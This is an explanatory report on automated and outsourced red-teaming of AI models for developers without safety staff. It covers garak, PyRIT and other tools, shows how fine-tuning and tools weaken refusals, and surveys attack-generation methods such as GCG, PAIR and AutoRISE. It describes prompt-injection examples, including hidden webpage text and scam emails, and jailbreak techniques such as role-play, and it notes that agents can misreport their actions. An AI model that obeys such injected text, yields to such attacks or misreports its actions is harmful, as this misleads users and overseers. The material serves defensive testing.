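# Automated and outsourced red-teaming for AI developers without safety staff

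## What is AI red-teaming, and why would a small developer automate it or buy it?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its failures and fix them before someone else runs into them. The attacker can be a person typing into a chatbot, a program that sends thousands of prepared inputs, or a second AI model (an *attacker model*) that writes the inputs itself. The system under attack is the *target*. What counts as a failure depends on the target. It could be abusive text from a homework helper or a payment that nobody approved from an accounting agent.

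Large AI companies employ people to do red-teaming. In this report, a *small developer* is any organisation that trains, fine-tunes or builds on a model and has no dedicated safety staff, which can include a bank with ten thousand employees. Small developers can run free software, pay an outside firm, or skip the testing.

Red-teaming came to AI from computer security. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team has learned since. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), used the term broadly, for any organised attempt to find weaknesses in an AI system, often with the developer's cooperation. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field still has no agreement on the scope of red-teaming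 or on how to assess its results. Some companies use the term for a full security assessment and others for a check on one feature.

Red-teaming differs from benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. It makes models easy to compare, but it can only measure harms that someone had in mind when writing the questions. Red-teaming takes much more human effort, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, but it can find harms that nobody had listed or that exist only in a particular product. Many red-teaming tools come with *probes*, which are packaged sets of test inputs that each test for one kind of failure. If the inputs are the same for every target (*static* attacks), the exercise is close to benchmarking, even if it is called red-teaming. An *adaptive* attack changes depending on how the target responds.

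The other related practice is penetration testing, in which a hacker breaks into a network or program with the owner's permission. The flaws it finds can usually be reproduced and explained, and their severity is fairly easy to grade. With a model that generates text, the same input may fail several times and then succeed, nobody can say exactly why it worked, and whether the result is harmful depends partly on policy. An AI product still needs both kinds of test. When Microsoft's team examined an AI video service, it got in through an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video component, rather than through the AI model.

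### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the attack success rate

A chat model's maker trains restrictions into it. The developer of an application usually adds a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's messages.

A *jailbreak* is user input that gets a model to break its own rules. For example, a model trained not to swear might do so when a user asks for a scene about a foul-mouthed pirate. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists this kind of role-play among the standard methods in its catalogue of attacks.

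*Prompt injection* is input that overrides the instructions a system should follow. In direct prompt injection, the user types that input. For example, a customer might get a shoe shop's assistant to ignore the shop's instructions and answer only in limericks. In indirect prompt injection, the input is hidden in content that the system reads. A food blogger might put a line in white type on a white page, asking any AI that summarises the recipe to call these the best pancakes in the country. Someone who asks for a summary would then read the praise without knowing about the hidden line. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a more harmful version, in which a hidden instruction in a scammer's email makes the victim's own email assistant present a malicious link. NIST attributes the weakness to language models taking in data and instructions through the same channel, and compares it to SQL injection,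 a decades-old problem in databases.

The usual score for a batch of attacks is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks (or of attack goals) that a judge marks as successful. If the judge marks 30 of 200 attacks as successful, the rate is 15%. The *judge* may be a person, a rule that searches for certain words, or another model, so the rate depends on the judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that red-teaming used to yield mainly qualitative information about weak spots, and that people increasingly use it to produce numbers for comparing systems.

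### Three developers without safety staff

A company that makes software for clinics might download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on the company's own examples. Or it might download a version that a stranger has already fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) describes organisations that do this without the original training recipe or the budget to redo the safety training, and that must then decide whether to ship.

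A start-up that builds an agent is in a different position. An agent is a system in which a model acts through tools, for example by sending email or changing a booking. The start-up does not train or run the model, which is hosted on another company's servers. It writes the system prompt, connects the tools and supplies the data. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all use GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. The index covers prominent products, many from very large companies, and records only what developers disclose, but a start-up with no safety staff seems unlikely to do better.

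A small laboratory that trains its own model, perhaps for a language that the big developers serve poorly, starts with no safety training or test results from an earlier developer. Han and Takahashi's figures for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, give some idea of how such a model might perform. The version without Meta's instruction and safety training scored about 17 points lower on safety than the finished one, and about 35 points lower on resisting requests for help with cyberattacks.

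### Why the model maker's tests do not carry over

The clinic-software company and the start-up can both cite the model maker's tests. Those tests covered the model as released, and both companies have changed it since.

Fine-tuning is the best-measured change. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, which have 8 to 32 billion parameters. All the training data were harmless: general instructions with answers, programming tasks, school maths problems and medical exam questions. Most runs used just 1,600 examples and LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The researchers then gave each version 288 harmful requests and used a language model to label the answers.

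In 84 of the 138 versions, the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests as released. Training it on general instructions or programming tasks raised this to 34–59% with LoRA and 54–84% with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Training it on maths or medical-exam data left the rate at around 1%.

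A firm can't fully predict from its type of data whether training will make a model less safe, so it has to measure the version it will ship. The same maths problems that did Llama no harm raised compliance in another model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. Repeating a run with only the random seed changed moved the result by as much as 26 points.

Cao and colleagues also fitted a simple classifier to each original model's internal states, froze it, and applied it to the fine-tuned versions. It still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138, but the link between that distinction and a refusal had weakened. This may make repair easier, though they left testing that to later work. Every dataset was in English, no human labelled the answers, and they tested no model above 32 billion parameters. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, but a jump from 0.7% to 34% or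 more is too large to be explained by labelling errors.

Some published fine-tunes are less safe than the original model and some are safer, and tests of the same fine-tune can disagree. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, put 1,100 high-risk medical questions to a range of models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them, a medical version called UltraMedical to 61.2%, and a different medical version to 4.8%. Yet *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a consistent safety improvement in UltraMedical, while several other medical models got worse. A clinic that had seen only one of these tests would have had little basis for predicting the other's result. Han and Takahashi found an average safety drop of 4.9 points across public derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B, but that average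 counts the raw model as a derivative. Without it the drop is about 3 points, and one of the remaining seven was 6 points safer than Meta's own version. They found no average drop in the Qwen family.

System prompts change behaviour too, though in a less useful way than one might hope. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models under eight families of system prompt. They separated two quantities that a plain refusal rate mixes up. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then z(H) − z(F) measures how well its refusals distinguish the two, and −½[z(H) + z(F)] measures how reluctant it is to refuse at all, where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The family of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in reluctance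 that other factors left over, against 8% for discrimination. A start-up that tells its agent to be as helpful as possible is therefore likely to loosen the maker's settings, and one that tells it to refuse when in doubt will turn away some harmless customers. (The three leading commercial models in the study got only about 30 requests each, so the result is weaker for them.)

Tools have a larger effect. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in conversation and then with tools and an instruction to act. Refusal rates fell in every model, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 94% to under 10%. An agent-style system prompt without tools made little difference, but showing the models the tools lowered refusals even when they were told to reply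 in words.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found that, of the harmful requests a model had refused in chat, 10% to 52% still led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available, depending on the model. The model with the 10% rate looks safer than it is because it rarely called a tool; whenever a harmful request did get it to call one, the call was unsafe. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which tested models that read images as well as text, found that a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed to refuse 13.6% of harmful requests without tools and 18.1% with them. That increase is much smaller, but it matters more to a start-up building on somebody else's model.

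Private data can supply an answer that the model would not have given alone. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 6.4% of harmful questions by itself and 41.3% when one of the Wikipedia documents it received contained the answer. It is less clear whether harmless documents also make models less safe. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that they raised Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers from 0.3% to 7.9%. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, documents on the right topic but without the answer made some models less safe and left others as safe as before or safer.

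### The five jobs of a red team

An in-house team does more than attack the model. It first has to decide what could go wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the possible damage and working backwards, since the same model is far more dangerous when summarising patient records than when helping with short stories. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) makes a similar point about a bank's chatbot, for which probes unrelated to banking produce a misleading score.

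The next step after an attack is to judge the results. Microsoft's team finds that a model can do this well enough for content such as hate speech, but it calls in specialists for medicine or cybersecurity. Someone then has to fix the problems. At Microsoft the product teams do this, because the red team's task ends at identifying risks. Finally, someone has to retest, because a fix can create a new vulnerability and the product keeps changing.

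Free frameworks such as garak and PyRIT are designed to automate the attacks and much of the judging, and they make retesting easy because the developer can repeat the same run at any time. Testing firms also offer to do this work, and they usually help decide what to test. Either way, the developer still has to do most of the fixing, even if a firm recommends the changes. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, says the developer who fine-tuned a model is best placed to measure and repair the resulting damage.

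Small developers have a clear reason to automate red-teaming or buy it. Srivastava and colleagues describe manual red-teaming as slow, costly and dependent on skilled people, and even Microsoft found fully manual testing impractical once it had dozens of AI products to cover. But Microsoft built PyRIT to help a team of experts do more testing, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn against using such tools to remove people from the process. A small developer has no such team and would be using the software in place of one, so the software would have to do much more.

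### In-house, contracted and independent testing

In-house testers know the system and can follow a problem until someone fixes it, but they answer to the company whose product they criticise.

A contracted tester is an outside firm or person the developer pays to test its system. The developer normally decides what is in scope and who reads the results. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with people who do red-teaming, including staff at outsourcing firms that test other companies' systems. Those staff described their work as simulating an adversary to detect technical risks, which are only some of the things that could go wrong with a product.

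An independent tester is an outsider whom the developer neither pays nor directs, such as an academic group or a member of the public who happens to find a flaw. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues argue in *FLARE-AI* (2026) that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially when people use a system in settings its developers never considered. *Reality Check* (2025) also argues for public red-teaming, in which ordinary users may expose failures across languages and cultures that experts would not think to look for. Organised programmes of this kind are rare, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025).

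A small developer that buys a test is buying contracted testing, even if the vendor calls it independent. Independent scrutiny is harder to get, since researchers have more reason to study a famous model than an obscure company's booking agent. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting channels, and the ones that model makers run for their own systems belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Someone who finds a flaw in the booking agent would have to try a general body such as the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software vulnerabilities, or write to whatever address the start-up lists.

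## How do the open red-teaming frameworks work?

garak and PyRIT are both free Python programs that send inputs to a target, collect the replies and have a judge mark them. garak comes with a large stock of ready-made attacks, and one typed command starts them. PyRIT began as a set of parts for people who already had an attack in mind and wanted help carrying it out. It has since gained a ready-made scanner, but a beginner will still get a first result sooner with garak.

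### One garak run from start to finish

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled *garak* on Nmap, a network scanner from 1997. Nmap sends packets of data across a network and uses the replies to identify the machines and services there. Similarly, garak sends prompts to a target and uses the replies to identify its weaknesses. Neither program needs access to the target's internals. However, deciding whether an answer is harmful takes more judgement than deciding whether a network port is open.

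The program has grown since that paper. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes version 0.18.0, which has more than 190 probes. They cover jailbreaks, prompt injection, leaked training data, invented software packages and abusive text, and some newer ones test agents or use images and audio. One probe uses a role-play about a grandmother to try to get a Windows 10 product key from the model. It is a convenient example for showing how a run works.

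The run starts with the *generator*, which is garak's confusing name for the connection to the target. The generator logs in, sends a prompt and returns the reply. garak has generators for models on the user's own computer, for the large providers' APIs (interfaces that let other programs use a model), and for any web address that accepts and returns text. A firm with a chatbot should normally use the last of these, because it reaches the bot with its system prompt, documents and filters in place. If the firm connects garak to the bare model instead, it won't be testing the product it sells. garak's default settings supply a placeholder system prompt, which tells the model only that it is an AI model and that this is a system prompt. The firm can paste its own system prompt into the settings file, but the test will still leave out the documents and filters.

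The *harness* organises the run. The default harness goes through the chosen probes one by one and looks up each probe's recommended detectors. An alternative harness runs every chosen probe against every chosen detector, which takes longer and is mainly useful to someone who distrusts the recommendations.

The probe then writes its prompts and wraps each in a record called an *attempt*, which will also hold the replies. By default garak sends every prompt five times, since a model can refuse a request on one try and comply on another. Some probes can produce almost any number of prompts, so the default settings aim for at most 256 per probe.

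The user can insert a *buff* between the probe and the target to alter the prompts before garak sends them. One buff paraphrases the prompts with a small model that runs on an ordinary processor. Another uses DeepL to translate them into languages for which models have had little training data. Buffs are off by default. When a user switches one on, garak sends only the altered prompts unless the user also asks for the originals, so a scan with a buff may miss problems that a scan without one would find.

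*Detectors* score each reply between 0 and 1. Each detector looks for one kind of failure, and garak counts a score of 0.5 or more as a *hit*. The main detector for the grandmother probe looks for text in the format of a product key (five groups of five characters), so a made-up key would presumably count. A second detector checks whether the model failed to refuse, but garak runs such extra detectors only on request. Most detectors search for keywords or use a small classifier, and both methods make errors.

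An *evaluator* then counts passes and failures for each pair of probe and detector. garak's *Reading the results* describes a 12-second scan from 2023 in which a profanity probe collected 20 replies from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One keyword list matched none of the replies, and garak printed PASS. Another list, of insults about mental disability, matched three, and garak printed FAIL with a failure rate of 15%.

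garak's *Reporting* describes the three files that a run produces. The full report has one record per line and includes the prompts, replies and scores. The *hit log* contains only the successful attempts and is the file to open first. The third file is a web page that summarises the scores. An auditor with the full report can read every prompt and reply and rescore the replies with a different judge.

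### garak's adaptive probes

Many of garak's probes follow a fixed plan. Derczynski and colleagues thought this made an audit brittle, so they added an attack-generation probe, atkgen. In it, an attacker model starts a conversation with the target, reads each reply, and writes a next message meant to push the target towards abusive language. The conversation lasts up to five turns by default and can end sooner, for example if the target starts to repeat itself.

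To make the attacker model, the researchers took a public collection of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They ran a toxicity detector on the chatbot's replies, kept the conversations it flagged, and trained GPT-2 to imitate the human side. The probe scores its results with the same detector, which keeps the definition of toxicity consistent, but the attacker model learned only from the kinds of abuse that the detector can recognise.

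In the 2024 tests, atkgen got toxic replies from all seven targets, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta. The tests were small, with ten or twenty short conversations per target (the paper gives both figures). Derczynski and colleagues couldn't get full results for Cohere's models because the company's API rejected the attacker's prompts as too toxic. A small developer that tests through a provider's API could have the same problem.

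They also thought their training data was already out of date, since model makers had used the same conversations to make models safer. To fix this, they let users retrain the attacker model on successful attacks from their own scans. garak's current documentation still lists a GPT-2 attacker and a single goal, toxicity, so a developer who runs atkgen against a 2026 model and gets no hits has learned very little about the model's safety.

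GOAT, one of two newer and more useful probes, gives the attacker model a goal and up to five turns to reach it. Before each message, the attacker writes down what it observed and what it plans to do. The default attacker is a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B. garak's maintainers advise using three different models as attacker, target and judge, because a model that fills two of these roles may miss successful attacks.

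The other probe, Agent Breaker, is for agents with tools. It identifies the tools from a description or by querying the agent. A much larger attacker model then looks for a weakness in each tool and makes up to five attempts to exploit it, starting a new conversation each time and using earlier failures to adjust the attack. According to garak's documentation, the probe judges whether an attack worked from its conversation with the agent. An agent might report deleting a file when it hadn't, or the reverse, so the developer should also check the tools' logs.

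Both probes are off by default, so the default scan leaves out the one that best fits the start-up's agent.

### A multi-turn test in PyRIT

Suppose a furniture shop gives refunds for 30 days, and a tester wants to know whether a customer could persuade its chatbot to promise a refund after 90 days. garak has no probe for this. In PyRIT, the tester would start by entering that promise as the *objective*.

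Microsoft's *Releases* defines an objective as what the tester wants to achieve and a prompt as a message sent to the target. An attacker model, which PyRIT calls the adversarial chat, reads the objective and writes the first prompt, perhaps a friendly question about a sofa that arrived late. The target bot receives this prompt but never the objective.

The prompt can then pass through one or more *converters*, which do much the same thing as garak's buffs. A converter might translate the prompt, encode it or change its tone. The *target* component sends the result to the bot and returns the answer.

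A *scorer* evaluates the bot's reply. It might check, for example, whether the system blocked the prompt or whether the attack achieved its objective, according to Microsoft's documentation. Here the scorer would probably be another language model with instructions on what counts as promising a refund. If the scorer finds no such promise, the attacker model gets the bot's reply and this feedback and tries again, perhaps by claiming that an employee had already agreed to the refund. The loop stops when the scorer reports success or the conversation reaches a turn limit.

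The component that runs this loop is called the *attack*. Older guides call it an orchestrator and use other names that no longer exist in the current version. *Memory* stores the messages and scores. PyRIT looks up the earlier turns there because a language model needs them to continue a conversation. The tester can also read the whole exchange afterwards.

The parts are interchangeable, so the shop could keep the objective and the scorer, replace the model behind its bot, and run the test again. Each turn costs money, though, because it needs a call to the attacker model, one to the bot and usually one to the scorer. A ten-turn conversation takes about 30 calls, or more if a converter also uses a model. The shop also has to write an objective and a scoring rule that match its real refund policy, which isn't built into the software.

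According to Microsoft (2024), its red team started PyRIT in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts and added features as it tested new kinds of system. In one exercise on a Copilot product, the team picked a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts, and used PyRIT to score the replies. This took hours instead of the weeks that manual work would have taken. People then examine the weak spots it finds more closely.

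A small developer can now start with less work than that team did. Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes a command-line scanner and a graphical interface alongside the Python framework. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* covers a set of ready-made scenarios that borrow garak's idea of hiding a harmful request in an unusual encoding. Microsoft (2025) announced new features for the hosted AI Red Teaming Agent on its Foundry cloud platform, which uses PyRIT and has more than 20 attack strategies. The agent was still in preview at the time.

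### Other open tools

Promptfoo is a tool for testing AI applications, including by red-teaming. The developer doesn't need to program anything, only to describe the application's purpose in a settings file, and a model writes attacks to suit it. A description of the furniture shop's bot should produce attacks about orders and refunds. In Promptfoo, a "plugin" is a type of failure and a "strategy" is a way of delivering an attack. Praetorian, a security company with a rival scanner, counts 119 plugins and 36 strategies.

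The company Giskard offers an open Python library and a paid product, the Hub. Derczynski and colleagues described its set of probes in 2024 as focused but small, and the range has widened since then. Giskard's *Harmful Content Generation* lists GOAT and Crescendo among the Hub's attacks. Crescendo leads a model towards harmful content through a series of small, harmless-looking steps. Developers should check whether these attacks come with the free library or only with the Hub.

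Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a general framework for evaluating models. A test in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a solver that works through them with the model, and a scorer. Inspect can also run an agent inside a sandbox, where the agent's actions can do no damage. It suits a small lab that trains its own model and has someone who can write tests, but not a company that wants a list of its chatbot's weaknesses within days.

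Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, builds on Inspect. The tester describes a situation in ordinary language. Over many turns, an auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools, while the target model acts within the simulation. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception or flattery. Petri is better suited to studying how a model behaves than to finding flaws in a finished product, because it doesn't use the product's real tools or data.

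Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard identifies the AI software that a company is running, such as the server that hosts a model, and checks it against a list of known vulnerabilities, which the other frameworks mostly don't do. Microsoft's team got into the AI video service through an outdated component, which a prompt scanner would not have checked for. AI-Infra-Guard can also examine the add-ons that give agents their tools and test for jailbreaks.

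| Tool | Licence | What it attacks | Static or adaptive | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Apache 2.0 | Models and chat applications; agents with an optional probe | Both; the strongest adaptive probes are off by default | Command line; Python for new probes |
| PyRIT | MIT | Models and applications | Both | Command line for ready-made scans; Python and some red-teaming knowledge for custom attacks |
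| Promptfoo | MIT | Applications, including agents | Both; a model writes attacks to fit the application | Command line and a settings file |
| Giskard | Apache 2.0 for the library; the Hub is paid | Chat applications and agents | Both in the Hub | Python for the library; less for the Hub |
| Inspect | MIT | Whatever the user writes a test for | Depends on the test | Python and experience in designing tests |
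| AI-Infra-Guard | Open source | Software around the model, agent add-ons, models | Mostly checks for known flaws | Some system administration |
| Petri | MIT | A model's behaviour in simulated situations | Adaptive | Command line, and care in describing situations |

For a developer without safety staff, garak and Promptfoo are the easiest places to start. They complement each other because garak repeats the same known attacks each time, while Promptfoo tailors its attacks to the product. PyRIT becomes worthwhile once the developer can name a specific failure it fears. The start-up with the agent could use PyRIT earlier than most. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) tested PyRIT by hand on threats such as misused tools and poisoned memory, and lists automated testing and multi-turn dialogue among its strengths.

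### A worked scan of a customer-service bot

A small firm wants to scan its customer-service bot with garak. It picks 20 probes that send 100 prompts each and keeps the default of five tries per prompt:

20 × 100 × 5 = 10,000 calls to the bot.

Providers charge by the *token*, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Suppose each call sends 1,000 tokens (800 of system prompt and 200 of attack) and gets 300 back. The scan's 10,000 calls then use 10 million input tokens and 3 million output tokens. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens at its launch in October 2025. At those rates, the firm pays $10 for input and $15 for output, or $25 in total.

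If the bot adds 5,000 tokens of help pages to every call, input rises to 60 million tokens and the total cost to $75. A model that costs five times as much would bring that to $375. Providers usually charge for a model's reasoning as output, even when the user never sees it. A full scan would also cost more. If 190 probes each sent 256 prompts five times, that would be 243,200 calls, or about $608 under the first set of assumptions. A real default scan would differ, because some probes are off and many have fewer prompts. Abhiraj-GetGarak reported, in a request to garak's developers for a spending limit, that scans of commercial models could cost hundreds of dollars, which is consistent with these figures.

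The calls also take time. garak sends them one at a time by default, so 10,000 calls at three seconds each take more than eight hours. Sending ten at once would cut this to about 50 minutes. If 5% of the replies are hits, somebody has to read 500 of them, which takes another eight hours at a minute each. The reading will probably cost the firm more than the calls.

Suppose one of the 20 probes, which tests for prompt injection, gets 25 hits in its 500 replies. garak prints FAIL, as it would for a single hit, and reports an attack success rate of 5% with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 3% to 7%. The interval accounts for chance variation and also for detector errors if garak has measured the detector's error rate. Otherwise, garak assumes the detector makes no errors.

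The 25 hits could mean two quite different things. Perhaps five prompts worked every time and the other 95 never did. Or perhaps 25 prompts each worked once in five tries. garak separates these cases with a measure called *hit@k*, the chance that at least one of k tries with the same prompt succeeds. If a prompt had n tries and c of them were hits, then

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. garak averages the result over all prompts. In both cases hit@1 is 5%. In the first case hit@5 is also 5%, because trying again gains the attacker nothing. In the second, hit@3 is 15% and hit@5 is 25%. The second bot looks equally safe on the usual score, but an attacker with a little patience could get through with a quarter of the prompts.

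The web page also grades the bot from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), both on its own rate and in comparison with other systems that garak's maintainers have recently tested. Each group of probes gets the grade of its worst probe, so that an average doesn't hide one serious failure. A good comparative grade means that the bot did better than most of the other systems, but it may still have done badly if most of them did.

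The firm can't use the report to rank its problems. Garak's *FAQ* says that scores from different probes can't be compared, and it answers "No" when asked whether the results have scientific validity. If the prompt-injection probe scores 5% and an abuse probe 15%, the abuse probe may just contain easier attacks. The firm can compare one probe's scores before and after a fix if it keeps the settings and the version of garak the same.

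garak also doesn't know what the bot is supposed to do. Derczynski and colleagues argue that a model without a policy has no failures, since nobody has said what it mustn't do. An experimental feature, which garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes as incomplete as of July 2026, goes some way towards dealing with this. It first checks whether the target shows a behaviour without any attack, so that the user can tell whether the attack made a difference. The firm still has to say which behaviours it minds.

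The most expensive failures for this firm might be a false promise about a refund or the disclosure of another customer's address. Passing 20 general probes does little to rule out either. The firm would have to write its own garak probe in Python to test for them, and find or write a matching detector. The 2024 paper also places weak access controls and similar flaws in the surrounding software outside garak's scope. So if the bot can look up any order number without checking who is asking, it could pass all 20 probes and still give out addresses to anyone who guesses a number.

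garak also has gaps in languages other than English. Its probes were only in English in 2024. The current version can translate prompts and detector keywords, but garak's *Translation Support* warns that the feature still depends heavily on English and that many of the classifiers load English models. A firm whose customers write in Portuguese would need a Portuguese speaker to read a sample of the replies, including some that garak passed.

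## How are new attacks generated automatically?

PyRIT's test of the refund bot and garak's GOAT probe both work by trial and error, and so do most published methods for generating attacks. They share one loop:

1. Take a goal, such as getting the furniture shop's bot to promise a refund after 90 days, and write a first attack.
2. Send the attack to the target and record the reply.
3. Have the judge score the reply.
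4. Stop if the attack succeeded or the budget has run out.
5. Otherwise keep the best attacks so far, revise them in the light of the replies and scores, and go back to step 2.

Most of the skill in generating attacks is in revising the ones that fail. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) splits revision into criticism, which works out why the last attack failed, and proposal, which writes the next one. The attacks were tested on simulated agents for telecoms, office workflows, customer records and coding. When a separate session of the same model did both jobs, attacks succeeded on 57.3% of tasks. Success rose to 63.2% when the target explained the failure in the same session where it had happened, and the separate attacker received that explanation. The target's session still holds its reasoning and the results of its tool calls.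 Removing the reasoning lowered the success rate by 6 to 17 points. A start-up could copy this arrangement because it controls its own agent's sessions.

### What changes between rounds

Perez and colleagues started this line of work in 2022 by having one language model write test inputs for another. Their simplest method generated many inputs and used a classifier to pick out the ones that worked. Later methods differ mainly in what they change from one round to the next, which also determines how much access to the target model they need.

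GCG, from 2023, adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request, then swaps individual tokens in that string to try to make the model comply. It chooses swaps using the model's *gradient*, a calculation of how small changes to the input would change the output. It tries a batch of promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. The result usually looks like gibberish. GCG needs the model's weights, so the clinic-software company could run it on its open-weight model, but the start-up couldn't run it on a model behind an API. The start-up could try strings found on another model, but *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) notes that such attacks often transfer poorly.

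PAIR, also from 2023, changes the whole message. Its attacker model rewrites the attack after each reply, as PyRIT's does, so PAIR only needs to send text to the target and read the answers. *Tree of Attacks* adds a search, in which the attacker model writes several revisions of each attack, the program drops those that are off-topic or score badly, and the attacker model revises the rest.

Rainbow Teaming (2024) keeps a grid of attacks, with kinds of harm as rows and styles of attack as columns, instead of a single best attack. For the furniture shop, the rows might be false refunds, leaked addresses and insults, and the columns might be role-play, false authority and a switch of language. In each round, a model rewrites an attack from one cell to suit another, and the new version replaces the attack already in that cell if it works better. A role-play attack therefore competes only with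 other role-play attacks aimed at the same harm. This method also needs only text access to the target.

When the target is an agent, the attacker can also change where it puts the attack. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that can use the user's message, a tool, an add-on skill, the data that the agent reads, or a combination of these. Its judges check what happened in the simulated environment, such as whether a payment went through, whereas garak's Agent Breaker relies on the agent's own account. About a quarter of the attacks succeeded against Claude Code, the most robust agent they tested. The platform is open source, but building it took 16,000 hours of expert work and $120,000 in API credits, and some of the researchers work at a security vendor, Virtue AI. A start-up would need one of the 50 or so simulated environments to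 resemble its own.

### AutoRISE: a coding agent that rewrites the attack program

In all of these methods, a person wrote the program that runs the loop, and the program stays the same. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) lets a coding agent rewrite it. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, may edit one Python file, which sets out how to write attacks, how to mix techniques and which technique to use on which target. A separate program, which the agent can't edit, runs the file for five minutes. Three judge models from different companies then vote on each reply. The agent reads the results, writes down a guess about why the score moved, and edits the file again. It keeps an edit if the score goes up and undoes it otherwise.

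The score is

S = 0.60 × success + 0.10 × diversity + 0.10 × novelty + 0.10 × categories + 0.10 × targets.

Here *success* is the attack success rate, *diversity* measures how much the attacks differ from one another, and *novelty* is the share of attacks that don't closely resemble those from the last three rounds. The last two terms are the share of harm categories with at least three successes and the share of targets with at least one success.

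To test whether rewriting the program helps, the researchers ran three versions for 30 rounds each against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. An agent that could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique, had an average success rate of 46% over the last 13 rounds. An agent that could also add new techniques, described in words, averaged 64%, and one with full control of the file averaged 79%.

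They then made two full runs, one against four moderately well-defended models and one against two harder ones, and saved 200 attacks from each. On five models that neither run had attacked, the first set succeeded 40.0% of the time on average, compared with 23.0% for the best existing set. Much of that 17-point lead comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which is closely related to one of the models attacked during the run and on which the new set scored 88%. Without it, the lead is 8.5 points, and an older set did better on two of the remaining four models. The second set beat the best older set by about 16 points on o4-mini, which the agent had attacked during the run, and by as much on Grok 4 and Kimi-K2.5, which neither run had attacked. On GPT-5.2, the one well-defended model that was new to both runs, the second set succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the best older set.

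A saved attack may also fail the next time. When the researchers sent the second set again, only about 29% of the attacks that had succeeded on GPT-5.4 and about 43% of those on o4-mini worked again, although the overall success rates barely changed. If a developer fixes a bug and resends the attack once, a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the fix worked.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

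Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. The attacker writes several attacks on the same goal, the judge's scores become rewards, and training makes the wording of the better attacks more likely in future. Much of the recent work uses a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each attack only with the others in its group. An attack with reward r gets the weight

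A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a successful attack scores 1, a failed one scores 0, and 4 of 16 attacks on a goal succeed. Each success then gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and that goal adds nothing to the attacker's training.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) set out to train an attacker that could take any goal in plain words. They started from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and took their goals from garak. They trained on fifteen goals, mostly kinds of abusive language, and held back six others, including malware and invented software packages. For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and five yes-or-no questions for the judge to apply to the target's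 reply. The reward was 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one, and −0.2 for output with no readable attack.

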